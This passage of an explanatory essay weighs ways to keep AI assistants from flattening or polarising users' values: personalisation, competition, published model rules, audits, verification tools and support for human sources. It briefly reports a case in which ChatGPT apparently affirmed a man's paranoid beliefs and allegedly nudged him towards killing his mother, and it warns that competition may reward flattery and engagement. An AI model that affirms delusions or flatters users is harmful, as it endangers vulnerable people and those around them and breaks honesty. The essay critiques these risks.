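Personalisation reduces the pressure towards shared values by giving each user a different assistant. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, it preserved almost three times as much diversity as a shared assistant that learned from everybody. But users may end up in separate echo chambers, which would also undermine the agreement on facts that Williams and Matthews hope for. Vox describes an extreme case in which ChatGPT, after months of conversation, began to affirm a man's paranoid beliefs about his mother and allegedly nudged him towards killing her.

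A better version would adapt its advice to a user's values while giving everyone the same facts. Most of the systems Timoneda tested took the same position on climate change with every user, so this is at least partly possible. It works less well when the choice of facts depends on the user's values. An assistant that knows the woman is ambitious might reasonably tell her more about promotions than about her father's illness, and she would then have less reason to reconsider.

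Competition should help if rival assistants really differ, but so far they differ less than their branding suggests. Four of the six assistants in the Swedish study had very similar profiles, and the six in *DeliberationBench* shifted people's views in much the same way. If companies started to compete on values, users could sort themselves by politics and grow further apart. Competition can also reward flattery. Vox warns that a company that struggles to sell to businesses might try to maximise the time people spend with its assistant, as social media companies do. People could limit both problems by putting important questions to two assistants that lean differently, but few will do so.

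OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the rules they want their models to follow, which takes little effort. Outsiders can then compare what a company intends with what its product does, as they could with Grok's system prompts. But published rules don't show a leaning that nobody wrote down. Governments and pressure groups can also fight over the text, and a company may find it easier to improve the document than the model.

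Outside auditors would catch more if they measured changes in users' views as well as the content of answers. They could use the method of *DeliberationBench*, but it needs thousands of paid participants, and a routine update like the one to GPT-4o can make the results outdated. Companies could test their own users far more cheaply, but that would mean experimenting on people's values, and users should have to agree to it first. On questions with no agreed standard, such as whether to put career or family first, auditors could report only the direction and size of the change in users' views and let the public decide whether it is a problem.

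Tools for users seem more promising for facts than for values. Warnings have had mixed results in experiments. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that researchers found people trust a chattier chatbot more even when it is wrong, and that tools for checking its claims can make them more sceptical. But no tool can check whether a list of considerations is in the right order.

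Protecting independent human sources would maintain a supply of new and differing views, and of accurate information for the models. Those sources are already losing readers. *The Argument* cites a Pew study from March 2025 which found that people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the search results, and newer research which found that such summaries reduced outbound clicks by 38%. Governments could subsidise journalism or make AI companies pay for the material they use. Either policy would cost money, tend to favour established publishers, and require officials to decide who counts as a publisher.

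The most important human sources of values are probably friends, relatives, congregations and clubs, which are harder to subsidise. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, strong boundaries between groups can protect the habits that preserve variety, because people then learn mainly from their own group. Real boundaries like these also make it harder for a group to correct its mistakes. If the village kept its way of life by discouraging outside advice, the woman might never hear a good argument for taking the job.
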